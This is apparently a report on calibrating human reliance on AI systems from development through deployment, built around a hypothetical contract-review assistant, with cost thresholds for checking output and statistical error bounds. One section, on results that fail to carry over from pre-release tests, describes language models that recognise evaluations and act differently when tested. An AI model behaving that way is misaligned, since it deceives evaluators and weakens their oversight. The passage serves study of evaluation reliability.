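# Calibrating user reliance on AI systems from development through deployment

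## What calibrated reliance means and why it changes over a system's life

Calibrated reliance means depending on an AI system about as much as its performance on the task at hand justifies. The idea comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories, where operators got into trouble both by following machines that had gone wrong and by refusing to use ones that worked. Researchers now apply it to software that drafts, classifies and advises. Calibration is difficult in large part because the system changes, people learn more about it, and their habits in using it shift.

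A hypothetical firm signs several hundred contracts a year and buys an assistant, built on a language model, to help its contracts team. The assistant extracts payment dates, which anyone on the team can check in half a minute by opening the clause. It also flags risky clauses, such as a promise to cover another party's losses without limit. Checking a flag requires reading the contract with some legal judgement, and two competent reviewers may disagree. If the assistant fails to flag a risky clause, nothing on the screen shows it.

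Four parties have an interest in how much the team relies on the assistant. The developer is the software company that built it. The deployer is the firm, which put it into service and sets the rules for its use. The users are the contracts team, who work with its output. Affected persons are those subject to the resulting decisions, such as a supplier who gets paid late because of a misread date and who never chose to rely on the assistant. These parties do not all see the same evidence about the assistant.

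### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a state of the user's mind. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work starts, defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trustworthiness is a property of the system on a particular task. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) calls a system trustworthy in a scenario when it meets the user's requirements for that scenario. An assistant can therefore be trustworthy on typed supply agreements but not on scanned leases. Reliance is the user's behavior of accepting the output, acting on it or delegating to the system, with or without a check.

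People often rely on systems they do not trust. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use of AI tools is rising while trust in them is falling, based on a survey of more than 49,000 software developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of respondents used the tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted their accuracy and 33% trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them distrusted tools they used or planned to use. That need not be a mistake, since a programmer who distrusts the output and tests all of it may be relying on it to the right degree.

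*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with eight graduate students, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems, to examine why this happens. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided them, mostly for fear of looking incompetent. They used the AI despite doubting it, because it was always available and nobody was watching. One student called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. Eight interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, and the study recorded stated preferences rather than coursework habits. Still, the mechanism is plausible and carries over easily to an office with deadlines.

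Lee and See recognise that trust alone does not determine reliance. They draw on a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, and they treat trust as an attitude. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system and the user's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect the intention to rely on it. Time pressure and configuration errors can then stop the user from acting on that intention. One contract manager may therefore trust the assistant's date extraction but still type dates by hand because opening the assistant takes longer. Another may distrust its risk flags but still follow them on the last evening of the quarter.

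Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude. Liebherr and colleagues treat it as a belief, an "epistemic state" of the user. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still takes that view. Other writers have equated trust with the resulting behaviour. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) draws on a scheme in which trust includes belief, decision and action. Philosophers tend to require more than reliance. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) takes trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, and a way of treating someone as a person. On that view, people could rely on a mere tool but would not, strictly speaking, trust it. Lee and See's definition is the most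 common in research on AI, as *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) notes. But *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered a decade of studies and found no agreed definition of appropriate trust.

The student at two in the morning trusts the AI under a behavioural definition but not under Lee and See's. A firm that surveys attitudes and one that reads usage logs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same team trusts an AI system.

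Here trust means an attitude or belief, but reliance should be judged by behaviour. The date someone enters can harm a supplier, whatever that person feels about the software. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Trust still matters as one cause of behaviour, but it is not always the cause that needs attention. If the contracts team follows risk flags because it has no time to read the clauses, explaining the model's accuracy better may not change what the team does.

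### Misuse, disuse and the wrong goal

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for the two failures, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can bias people's decisions or lead them to stop monitoring a system. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. In a single decision, over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or redoing its work when it is right.

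False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers ignore how rarely the condition they want to detect occurs. This can happen with the contract assistant. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 clauses are risky, and the assistant flags 90% of them but also 10% of the harmless ones. It then raises 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so fewer than one flag in six is correct. It is reasonable for a reviewer with this experience to start ignoring the flags, but they will then ignore the 18 correct ones too.

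Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse, which is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. For example, a firm that halves its contracts team on the day the assistant arrives makes over-reliance likely before anyone has formed an opinion of the software.

Because there are two opposite failures, "more trust" cannot be the goal, although people with a product to sell or a purchase to justify tend to favour it. In *Trust Calibration in IDEs*, a position paper from a software company, Borg (2024) hopes to move sceptical programmers towards using AI to restructure existing code. Borg also reports that the raw output of leading language models of the time was correct in only 37% of the cases tested, so the sceptics were well calibrated about that output. The plan does include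 automatic safeguards to reject bad edits. This is the right order of work, because it improves what users receive before helping them notice the improvement.

Distrust deserves separate attention because a person may trust and distrust an AI system at the same time. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then fill in the most widely used trust questionnaire. The answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, rather than a single scale running from one to the other. A training course might therefore raise a team's trust score without changing its distrust, or it might reduce justified distrust.

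High acceptance is no better as a target. If the assistant gets 95% of dates right and a user accepts all of them, the user's results look excellent but include every wrong date. Raees and Papangelis would call this compliance. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong date would cause and how easily someone could have caught it.

### Why one level of trust is too coarse

Lee and See describe appropriate trust by three properties. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability, though some writers, including Borg, also use the word for the effort to restore that match. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A user who trusts an assistant that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system and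 a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a user's trust differs between the date extractor and the clause flagger. With high temporal specificity, trust changes when conditions do, such as when a batch of badly scanned contracts arrives.

Calibration alone is not enough, because a user can be right about an assistant's overall accuracy but wrong about its accuracy on each task. Suppose the assistant is right on 98% of dates and 70% of clause judgements, and produces equal numbers of each, so its overall accuracy is 84%. A user who expects 84% accuracy on both tasks will recheck dates that hardly need it and accept clause judgements without checking them when they should. Toreini and colleagues quote a more useful form of statement, in which A trusts B to do X when Z pertains. The contracts team might say, "We rely on the assistant for payment dates when the contract is typed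 and has a single payment schedule."

People can make such distinctions. Lee and See review experiments on simulated industrial plants in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But those operators were working with separate controllers. A contract assistant has the same name and writing style for both jobs, so its users may have much less information for telling them apart. Lee and See say that how specific operators' trust is depends on what information they receive and what they are trying to do.

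Reliance on the clause flags is harder to calibrate than reliance on the payment dates. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrating trust presupposes a known right answer, a stable standard and a fixed decision. They accept the approach for what they call small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, but not as a general method for large-world problems, where the goals themselves may be unclear. Payment dates are a small-world problem. Whether a clause is too risky depends partly on how badly the firm wants the deal, and an assistant that keeps flagging a type of clause may change what the firm regards as risky.

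The objection is sound but limited, and it is a reason to split the task. A lawyer can usually settle whether a clause departs from the firm's standard terms, so the firm can calibrate its reliance on the system's flags for that question. A flag is only one input to the decision about whether to sign, and someone still has to be responsible for that decision. Benk and Sokol warn that researchers often shrink a large problem into a small one to suit their methods, and a firm could do the same by coming to treat "no flag" as "safe to sign".

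### The four stages and what changes between them

A system's life has roughly four stages. During development, the developer is still building and changing it. During pre-release testing, the developer or deployer tries a near-final version on realistic work. In early use, real users depend on it under close watch, and in established use it has become routine. An update or a new task can send a system back to an earlier stage. The two jobs can also be at different stages, so the firm might treat date extraction as established while the clause flags are still in early use. Toreini and colleagues describe a similar cycle of design, development and deployment, with questions of trust arising at every point.

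The system itself changes, most obviously during development but also afterwards. Liebherr and colleagues list repairs, modifications and ageing hardware among the reasons a system's trustworthiness varies over its life cycle. For the contract assistant, more likely causes are a new underlying model, a reworded instruction to that model, or a new kind of contract. A new kind of contract changes the assistant's trustworthiness on the firm's work even if the software stays the same.

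Evidence about the system grows on a different schedule, so warranted reliance, the level that the available evidence and the stakes justify, is distinct from trustworthiness. An assistant may be excellent on the day it arrives, but a firm that has seen it read only 20 contracts has little reason to stop checking its work. After 2,000 contracts with few errors, the firm has a good reason, though the software is the same. The kind of evidence also changes. Early on, there may be only general test scores, which are a poor guide to a specific job. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compares an estimate of its own trustworthiness with an estimate of the user's trust. After running it, they identified three weaknesses in their design, one of which was that it started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence on the task. They give the example of a lawyer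 assessing evidence in an employment dispute, where privacy protections may cut the system off from outside sources and so degrade its citations, a problem that a general score would not reveal.

At first, users have no record to judge a system by, so their trust may rest on what it is for and what others say about it. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, operators who had read a description of an automatic controller's purpose began with high faith in it. Later, direct experience of the system's performance counts for more. But users get that experience only by using the system, so people who distrust it leave it alone, learn little about it, and go on distrusting it. Two people who start with slightly different attitudes can therefore end up with one delegating nearly everything to the system and the other nothing.

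High trust can also reinforce itself, because people monitor a trusted system less and so miss some of its faults. Users of the contract assistant can tell at once whether a date is right by opening the clause, but a missed risky clause may come to light only in a dispute years later, if ever. Months of using the flags without an apparent problem are therefore weak evidence that they work.

Trust also lags behind events. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes its movement fairly well. In its simplest form this is

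dT/dt = (P − T)/τ

where T is the user's trust, P is the performance the user currently sees, on the same scale, and τ is a time constant. If performance jumps to a new level and τ is ten working days, trust covers about 63% of the distance in the first ten days and about 86% in twenty. In one set of experiments a time-series model of this general kind accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. Real trust is less tidy than the equation. Lee and See note that the worst behaviour of a system weighs heavily, and that poor early reliability depresses trust even after the system improves.

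For these reasons, Ding and colleagues treat calibration as a process that needs continuous monitoring. The mismatch in timing is clearest after an update. The developer can replace the model overnight, but the firm's test results and the team's habits still come from the old version. Even if the new model is better, the firm can justify less reliance than before until someone has tested it on the firm's contracts.

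## Setting the level of reliance that development evidence supports

The firm tests the assistant on its own contracts and counts the errors. It then uses that count to decide whether the contracts team should check every date against the clause it came from or enter the dates unchecked. A payment date is either right or wrong, so for this task the firm only needs to compare the costs of the two options.

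### When a check pays for itself

Suppose the assistant gets a share p of dates wrong, and each wrong date that nobody catches costs the firm L in late fees, corrections and lost goodwill. Without checks, the firm loses pL per date on average. A check costs c in staff time and catches a share d of the errors. With checks, the firm pays c on every date and still loses (1 − d)pL to the errors that slip through. Checking is cheaper when

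c + (1 − d)pL < pL

which simplifies to

p > c/(dL)

If L = $500, c = $4 and d = 0.8, the threshold is 4/(0.8 × 500), or 1%. The $4 covers the half minute spent reading the clause, as well as finding the contract, breaking off other work and recording the result. The team should check every date if more than 1% are wrong, but below that rate the checks cost more than they save. If a check cost only 50 cents, the threshold would fall to 0.125%, and the firm should go on checking even a much better assistant.

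SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on quality control, describes an earlier version of this rule, by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, for factory inspection. A company should inspect every part if the share of bad parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. Otherwise it should inspect none. In Deming's example, a television manufacturer inspected every integrated circuit at 30 cents each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so inspection would have paid only if more than 1% of circuits were bad, and the actual share was 0.015%. With 60 circuits in a set, the company wasted $17.76 per television. Deming's version assumes that inspection finds every defect, but people reading contracts miss some errors, so the rule here includes d.

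Fixing an error also costs something. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this cost in a model of a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. In the notation used here, if redoing a date costs r and gives the right answer with probability q, the threshold becomes c/(d(qL − r)). With r = $10 and q = 0.95, it rises only to 1.08%, so the simple rule is good enough for dates, but it would be less accurate for clause judgements, where redoing the work may take a lawyer an hour.

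A bigger difficulty is that the person who checks may not bear the loss. Suppose a wrong date costs the firm $500 but costs the employee who entered it only $100 worth of trouble. The employee's threshold is then 5%. If the true error rate is 1.5%, the firm wants checks, but the employee rationally skips them. Huang and colleagues show that access to AI can make a worker less valuable to an employer in this way even if the worker has no bias and no mistaken beliefs about the system. Suppliers' losses raise the same problem for the firm. If a late payment costs a supplier $300 that the firm doesn't have to reimburse, counting that loss would lower the firm's threshold from 1% to 0.625%. The formula doesn't determine whose losses to count, but I would include the supplier's because the supplier never agreed to the risk.

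The model also predicts sudden jumps in behaviour. If two employees each have $500 at stake, one who catches 50% of errors has a threshold of 1.6% and one who catches 55% has a threshold of about 1.45%. At an error rate of 1.5%, the second employee should check everything and the first should check nothing. Real people are unlikely to switch so cleanly, but a manager who sees two similar employees treat the assistant in opposite ways should not assume that one of them is careless.

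The same comparison works for choosing between a light check and a thorough one. For chains of AI programs that pass work to each other, *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the condition under which a stronger check is worthwhile. Its extra cost must be less than the loss from an error multiplied by the chance of an error and by the extra share of errors the check catches. If a second reviewer costs another $6 per date and raises the catch rate from 80% to 95%, adding that reviewer is worthwhile only if more than 8% of dates are wrong, so one reviewer is enough here. The paper also notes that a check does nothing about errors that arise after it. If staff often mistype dates into the payment system, even a perfect check of the assistant has limited value.

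Checking all dates or none is best only if the dates look equally risky. If the assistant gives each date a useful score, the firm can do better. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that comparing costs then produces two cut-offs. Users accept outputs above the upper cut-off, reject those below the lower one, and properly check those in between.

### What thin evidence changes

So far p has been a known number. In practice the firm has only test results, and a small test can be badly misleading. A simple way to allow for this is to begin with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before testing. After e errors in n tests, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution:

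p ~ Beta(1 + e, 1 + n − e), with mean (1 + e)/(n + 2)

The 95% upper bound is the rate that p has a 95% chance of being below, given the prior and the results. The table shows this bound for four possible tests of the date extractor.

| Errors in tests | Mean estimate | 95% upper bound | Chance that the rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 | 4.5% | 13.3% | 81% |
| 2 in 200 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 67% |
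| 4 in 600 | 0.83% | 1.5% | 28% |
| 10 in 2,000 | 0.55% | 0.85% | 1% |

With two errors in 200, the firm should check, because at the mean estimate a $4 check prevents about $5.94 of expected loss. With ten errors in 2,000, a check prevents only about $2.20 of expected loss, and less than $4 even at the upper bound. The firm can then defensibly skip the check, provided that the new contracts resemble the tested ones.

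The result depends partly on the uniform prior. Two errors in 200 tests is a raw rate of 1%, exactly at the threshold, and the prior raises the estimate to 1.5%. Someone with good reason to expect a low error rate could choose a more favourable prior and reach a different answer. With 2,000 tests, the choice of prior has little effect.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method or the related Wilson interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The usual textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, which works well for large samples. For two errors in 200, however, it runs from about −0.4% to 2.4%, and an error rate cannot be negative. For zero errors in 20, it shrinks to a single point at 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the assistant makes no errors. In the paper's simulations with 100 test items, textbook intervals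 meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) adds that ranking models by the uniform-prior estimate gives the same order as ranking them by average score. Using this method to compare two assistants on the same tests will therefore change how confident a firm is in the result, but not which assistant ranks higher.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, which is often untrue of contract data. If the 2,000 dates come from 200 contracts with ten dates each, a contract with an odd layout may produce several errors at once. Bowyer and colleagues show that ignoring such clusters makes intervals too narrow. If the correlation between results within a contract is 0.3, a rough correction treats the 2,000 dates as about 540 independent ones. The mean estimate then rises only to about 0.7%, but the upper bound rises to about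 1.3%, which is above the threshold again. The firm would do better to test one date from each of many contracts than every date in a few.

Clause flags are much harder to test because a lawyer must first decide the correct answer for each one. The public data set CUAD contains 510 contracts, which law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost about $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract. Few firms would pay that for their own test set, so evidence on clause flags will probably remain limited long after there is good evidence on dates.

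Deciding whether a lawyer should also read a contract may not need precise evidence. Suppose each contract has one risky clause, and the assistant misses it 10% of the time. If a missed clause costs $20,000 on average, and a lawyer's reading costs $100 and catches 60% of the clauses the assistant missed, the reading saves more than it costs when the assistant's miss rate is above about 0.8%. Even if the loss estimate is ten times too high, that threshold rises only to about 8%, which is still below the assistant's 10% miss rate.

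### When to act on the mean and when on the bound

Expected loss rises in proportion to the error rate, so for a long run of small, separate decisions, acting on the mean error rate gives the lowest expected cost. The uncertainty around the mean does not matter, because the possibilities of a higher and a lower rate balance out. After four errors in 600 tests, a firm that cares only about average cost would stop checking, because each $4 check prevents only about $3.32 of expected loss. A firm acting on the upper bound would keep checking, and its extra caution would cost about 68 cents per date.

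Using the bound is often worth the expense. Errors may occur together, as when the assistant starts reading 4 March as 3 April on every contract from one office. Fifty late payments in a week could lose the firm a supplier, which is worse than fifty separate losses of $500. The bound also makes sense when a mistake is hard to reverse or affects people who had no say in the decision.

Another reason for caution early on is that checks produce information. A firm that checks needlessly will see this in its own records within a few months, but if it wrongly stops checking, nobody sees most of the errors, and the mistake can last. I would therefore use the bound at the start, even for fairly cheap errors, and let the firm check less as clean results accumulate. Even after routine checks stop, the firm should still do some checks. SPC for Excel stresses that a company following Deming's rule must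 still inspect enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable.

No statistical bound accounts for having run the wrong tests. The 0.85% upper bound after 2,000 dates allows for an unlucky sample of dates, but not for a new kind of contract. A firm needs to know where its error estimate came from to judge how far to trust it.

### Scoring how well performance is known

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) offers a format for such an account, meant to give users something shorter than a technical paper. The team comes mainly from Sandia and Los Alamos, two American national laboratories. An expert first names the user and the target task, then scores the system from level 1 to level 4 on five dimensions. Level 1 means that developers have not addressed the dimension in any way that helps users. To reach a higher level, the system must meet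 every requirement listed for it.

The table summarises the requirements and adds the scores from the paper's two example assessments. In one, a nuclear non-proliferation analyst uses ChatGPT with GPT-4 to answer questions about nuclear science. In the other, a seismic analyst uses PhaseNet, a specialised system, to identify the arrival of earthquake waves in ground recordings from Italy.

| Dimension | Level 2 (basic) | Level 3 (systematic) | Level 4 (comprehensive) | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
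|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | Results on a similar task | Systematic results on the target task, with some estimate of uncertainty | Results on every relevant aspect, including how well people do the job with the system | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | A list of the main biases, and at least one measure each of bias and robustness | Several measures on the target task, and advice to users on when to use the system | Measures of all known biases and the errors they cause | 2 | 1 |
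| Transparency | A rough idea among users of how outputs arise | An approximate but faithful understanding | An accurate understanding, confirmed in tests with users | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Some guardrails, and protections that users cannot verify | Tested guardrails, confidential inputs and known training data | Defences against sophisticated attacks, with trusted parties managing all known threats | 2 | 1 |
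| Usability | A basic interface and documentation | A usability-tested interface and full training | An interface that adapts to each user | 3 | 1 |

The performance score measures how well people know the system's performance, so a poor system can score highly. PhaseNet reaches level 3 because researchers measured it on Italian data and estimated the uncertainty. Its recall was 0.80 ± 0.05, so it missed about one wave arrival in five. ChatGPT did well on a general science benchmark but reaches only level 2, because nobody had tested it systematically on nuclear science. An analyst can plan around a known miss rate of 20%, perhaps by using a second method, more easily than around an unknown one.

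The firm would need to score the contract assistant's two jobs separately. Date extraction would reach level 3 on performance if the firm tested it on its own contracts with an error bound. Level 4 would also require measuring how accurately the team enters dates when using the assistant. Clause flagging would reach level 2 if the only evidence for it were a public legal benchmark.

However, the model does not specify how much to rely on a system. Two errors in 200 tests and ten in 2,000 would both earn level 3, but the checking rule produces opposite results for them. The firm should therefore use the score to describe the evidence and report the error rate and its bound beside it. Steinmetz and colleagues similarly propose presenting the scores along with performance information.

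The paper also acknowledges "some subjectiveness in criteria". Level 2 on performance requires results on a task "similar to the target task", and two experts could easily disagree about whether general science questions are similar to nuclear ones. The paper has only one expert score each system, so it does not measure whether experts would agree. A developer scoring its own product would have a reason to read the criteria generously. The all-or-nothing requirement also hides differences. ChatGPT gets level 1 on transparency because users cannot inspect its internal weights, even though it offers explanations that would count towards level 2.

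*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) also criticises maturity models in general, arguing that rating an organisation on a single scale hides important differences and that higher levels are not inherently better. This criticism applies only partly to the Sandia and Los Alamos model, which keeps five scores separate and whose creators expect levels 1 to 3 to often be the right target. But someone will be tempted to add up the scores, which would give ChatGPT 10 and PhaseNet 8. Those totals would not help anyone judge whether either system suits its job.

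More seriously, Steinmetz and colleagues do not test whether users who see the scores rely on AI systems more appropriately. They report finding the model very useful in conversations about trustworthiness, which is some evidence that it helps experts organise a discussion. But a member of the contracts team might mistake "level 3" for praise of the assistant and check its output less.

Testing for this would require an accepted measure of calibrated trust, which the American military has been trying to develop. In 2023 the Department of Defense and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. The center aims to help establish that AI systems are safe, reliable and trustworthy before soldiers receive them. According to Carnegie Mellon's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were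 no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust.

Measuring users' trust has turned out to be difficult. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Army study for the Center with 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top exercise to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. The researchers wrote a new trust questionnaire because existing ones were based mostly on civilians or young recruits with little field experience. When they analysed the answers, one group of positively worded questions about trust pointed in the negative direction. They concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, and attributed this to some confusing questions. The effort is worth continuing, but developers do not yet have a standard test that can certify that users' trust is calibrated.

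### Why pre-release results may not carry over

The most common problem is that the test differs from the work the system will do. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many used whatever items were easy to get. For instance, a mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score on it would not predict performance with larger numbers.

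*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measured one such gap. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that applies automated tests to models' fixes for real problems in open-source software. METR had four maintainers of such software review 296 AI-written fixes, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have accepted only about half of the fixes that passed the tests. This figure allows for noise in their judgements, since they accepted just 68% of human-written fixes that projects had adopted. On average, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automated score.

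The study shows that a user who read "60% on the benchmark" as "60% of fixes are ready to use" would have relied on the tested models far too much. It does not establish a limit on what AI can do. It covered models from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

Benchmarks can overstate or understate a model's ability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified as "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models had seen material from it in training, which inflates scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes tests that make models look worse than they are, because the tests were written to confirm one particular change to a program and are too strict to accept every valid solution.

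Even a realistic benchmark may leave out information that the checking rule depends on. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) argues that benchmarks usually ask many different questions once each, so they do not show whether a model would answer the same question correctly every time. They also tend to count all errors equally, although deleting a company's database is much worse than misspelling a command. The paper suggests that these omissions may help explain why models with good scores have failed in industry. The contracts firm can easily address both by running the same contract through the assistant ten times and recording how far off each wrong date is. A payment date that is a day late may cost almost nothing, whereas one that is a year late could end in court. Because errors can differ this much, an average loss of $500 is useful only if the mix of small and large errors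 stays about the same.

Inputs can also change while the task stays the same. Suppose all 2,000 test dates came from typed contracts, with an error rate of 0.5%, but 15% of incoming contracts are poor scans with an error rate of 6%. The overall error rate rises to about 1.3%, above the threshold. It makes sense for the firm to check only the scans, but it can do this only if it records scans and typed contracts separately.

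Research on language models gives some reason to expect such drops. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models with strong benchmark scores struggled with tasks in invented languages. It also cites earlier work in which controlled changes to school mathematics problems lowered scores. One of its examples, GPT-4, is far behind current models, so I would not use these results to predict how much the contract assistant's accuracy will fall. The firm can measure that by testing the assistant on contracts with changed date formats, added amendments and some badly scanned pages. In extreme cases, real operations cannot supply the data a system needs. MITRE's *ELATE v1.2* (2024), a list of questions for AI developers from an American research organisation, describes a predictive system that performed well when it had enough data. Real operations could never supply that much, and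 the programme's managers cancelled the system.

Some models can detect when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can distort results in both directions, because a model may behave well when it detects a test, or behave badly because it treats simulated actions as having no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models, which found internal signals of test recognition that researchers could manipulate. It argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measured.

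How much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test is still disputed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a model that researchers had trained to act differently when it recognised a test. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Developers can monitor how often a model remarks on being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model made such remarks at similar rates in safety tests and in real use, except in tests of attempts to break its safeguards. But the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

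More realistic tests seem to help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated use of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with real use and with traditional tests. On three measures of test awareness, the rates in simulation differed from those in real use by up to a factor of 2.6, but they were much closer than the rates in traditional tests.

I doubt that test awareness matters much for date extraction, since a model has little reason to misread a date only when nobody is testing it. It would matter more if the firm let the assistant approve payments or write to suppliers, because the firm would then be relying on how it behaves as well as how accurately it reads. In either case, the firm should test the assistant on real past contracts, sent through the software staff will use, with file names that don't mark them as tests.

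### Developers relying on their own unfinished system

The company that builds the assistant relies on it before any customer does. Its engineers may use early versions to label test contracts, sort error reports or decide what to fix next. They see more evidence about the system than anyone else, but their version is also the least settled. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) describes development and testing as a continuous loop, in which test results lead to changes that require new tests.

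Developers can therefore easily overestimate how much they know. If they test ten successive builds on 200 dates each, they have 2,000 results but only 200 on the current build. If two of those 200 are errors, the mean estimate of the error rate is 1.5%. Earlier results count only to the extent that later changes did not affect date extraction.

Choosing the build with the fewest test errors makes the reported error rate even less reliable. If all ten builds have a true error rate of 1.5% and their results are independent, there is about an 89% chance that at least one makes at most one error in its 200 tests. The developers would probably ship that build and report an error rate of 0.5% or less, although its true error rate is the same as the others'. They can avoid this by reserving a separate set of contracts and using it only once, to test the chosen build.

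Letting a system help grade itself can also mislead developers. Bean and colleagues found that 31% of the benchmarks they reviewed used language models to generate data, and 17% used one to judge answers. This saves a lot of work, but a judge built on the same model as the assistant may make the same mistakes. If that reduces the share of errors caught from 80% to 20%, the error rate at which a $4 check becomes worthwhile rises from 1% to 4%, and the developers will also underestimate the actual error rate they compare with that threshold.

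The right level of reliance during development depends on what developers do with the output. If an engineer is trying out a new build and a wrong date wastes $5 of time, the error rate above which checking is worth its cost is 100%, so checking is never worthwhile. If the same output goes into the accuracy figure that customers will see, one unnoticed fault could affect thousands of contracts, and careful checking is worth its cost. Developers can move from one use to the other without noticing, for example when labels generated for a quick experiment end up in the release test.

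Few studies directly examine how developers rely on their own unfinished systems. The closest evidence comes from people who knew AI or its prototypes well. In early 2025 METR found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source programmers. According to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, this surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench problems. Knowing the scores had not given them an accurate picture of the tools' usefulness. In the Army study, Mezzacappa and colleagues report that one live exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and that only four of six soldiers could finish a round of practice because a robot malfunctioned. These failures gave the soldiers good reason to distrust the prototypes, but taught them little about how far to rely on a repaired or redesigned version.

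The contract assistant's developers may have thousands of test results but none from the firm's own contracts, which the firm may be unable to share with them.

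## Sharing evidence when the parties have unequal access

The gap in evidence between the developer and the firm is one of several. The table shows what each party typically sees at each stage if nobody makes a special effort to share evidence.

| Stage | Developer | Deployer (the firm) | Users (the contracts team) | Affected persons (suppliers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Its own training data and the test results of every build, but often not the training data of the language model underneath | Sales material, perhaps with a summary of test results | Nothing | Nothing |
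| Pre-release testing | Its own test results, and the firm's only if the firm shares them | Test results on its own contracts, but no training data | The outputs they try out | Nothing |
| Early use | Failures that customers report, and usage data if the contract allows it | Logged corrections, spot checks and the first complaints | The errors they catch | Their own late payments, but not the cause |
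| Established use | Support requests, but few outcomes | Late fees and disputes, if someone traces them to the assistant | The errors they catch, which become fewer as they check less | Their own outcomes, and a reason if the firm gives one |

The developer knows a lot, but it also lacks a lot of evidence. If the firm pays a supplier late because of a wrong date, the only evidence is in the firm's accounts and perhaps an email complaining about it. A user who finds three wrong dates in amended contracts, meanwhile, cannot tell whether the developer already knows about the fault. Suppliers see the least, because they know that a payment is late but may not know that the firm uses an assistant.

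### The Epic sepsis model

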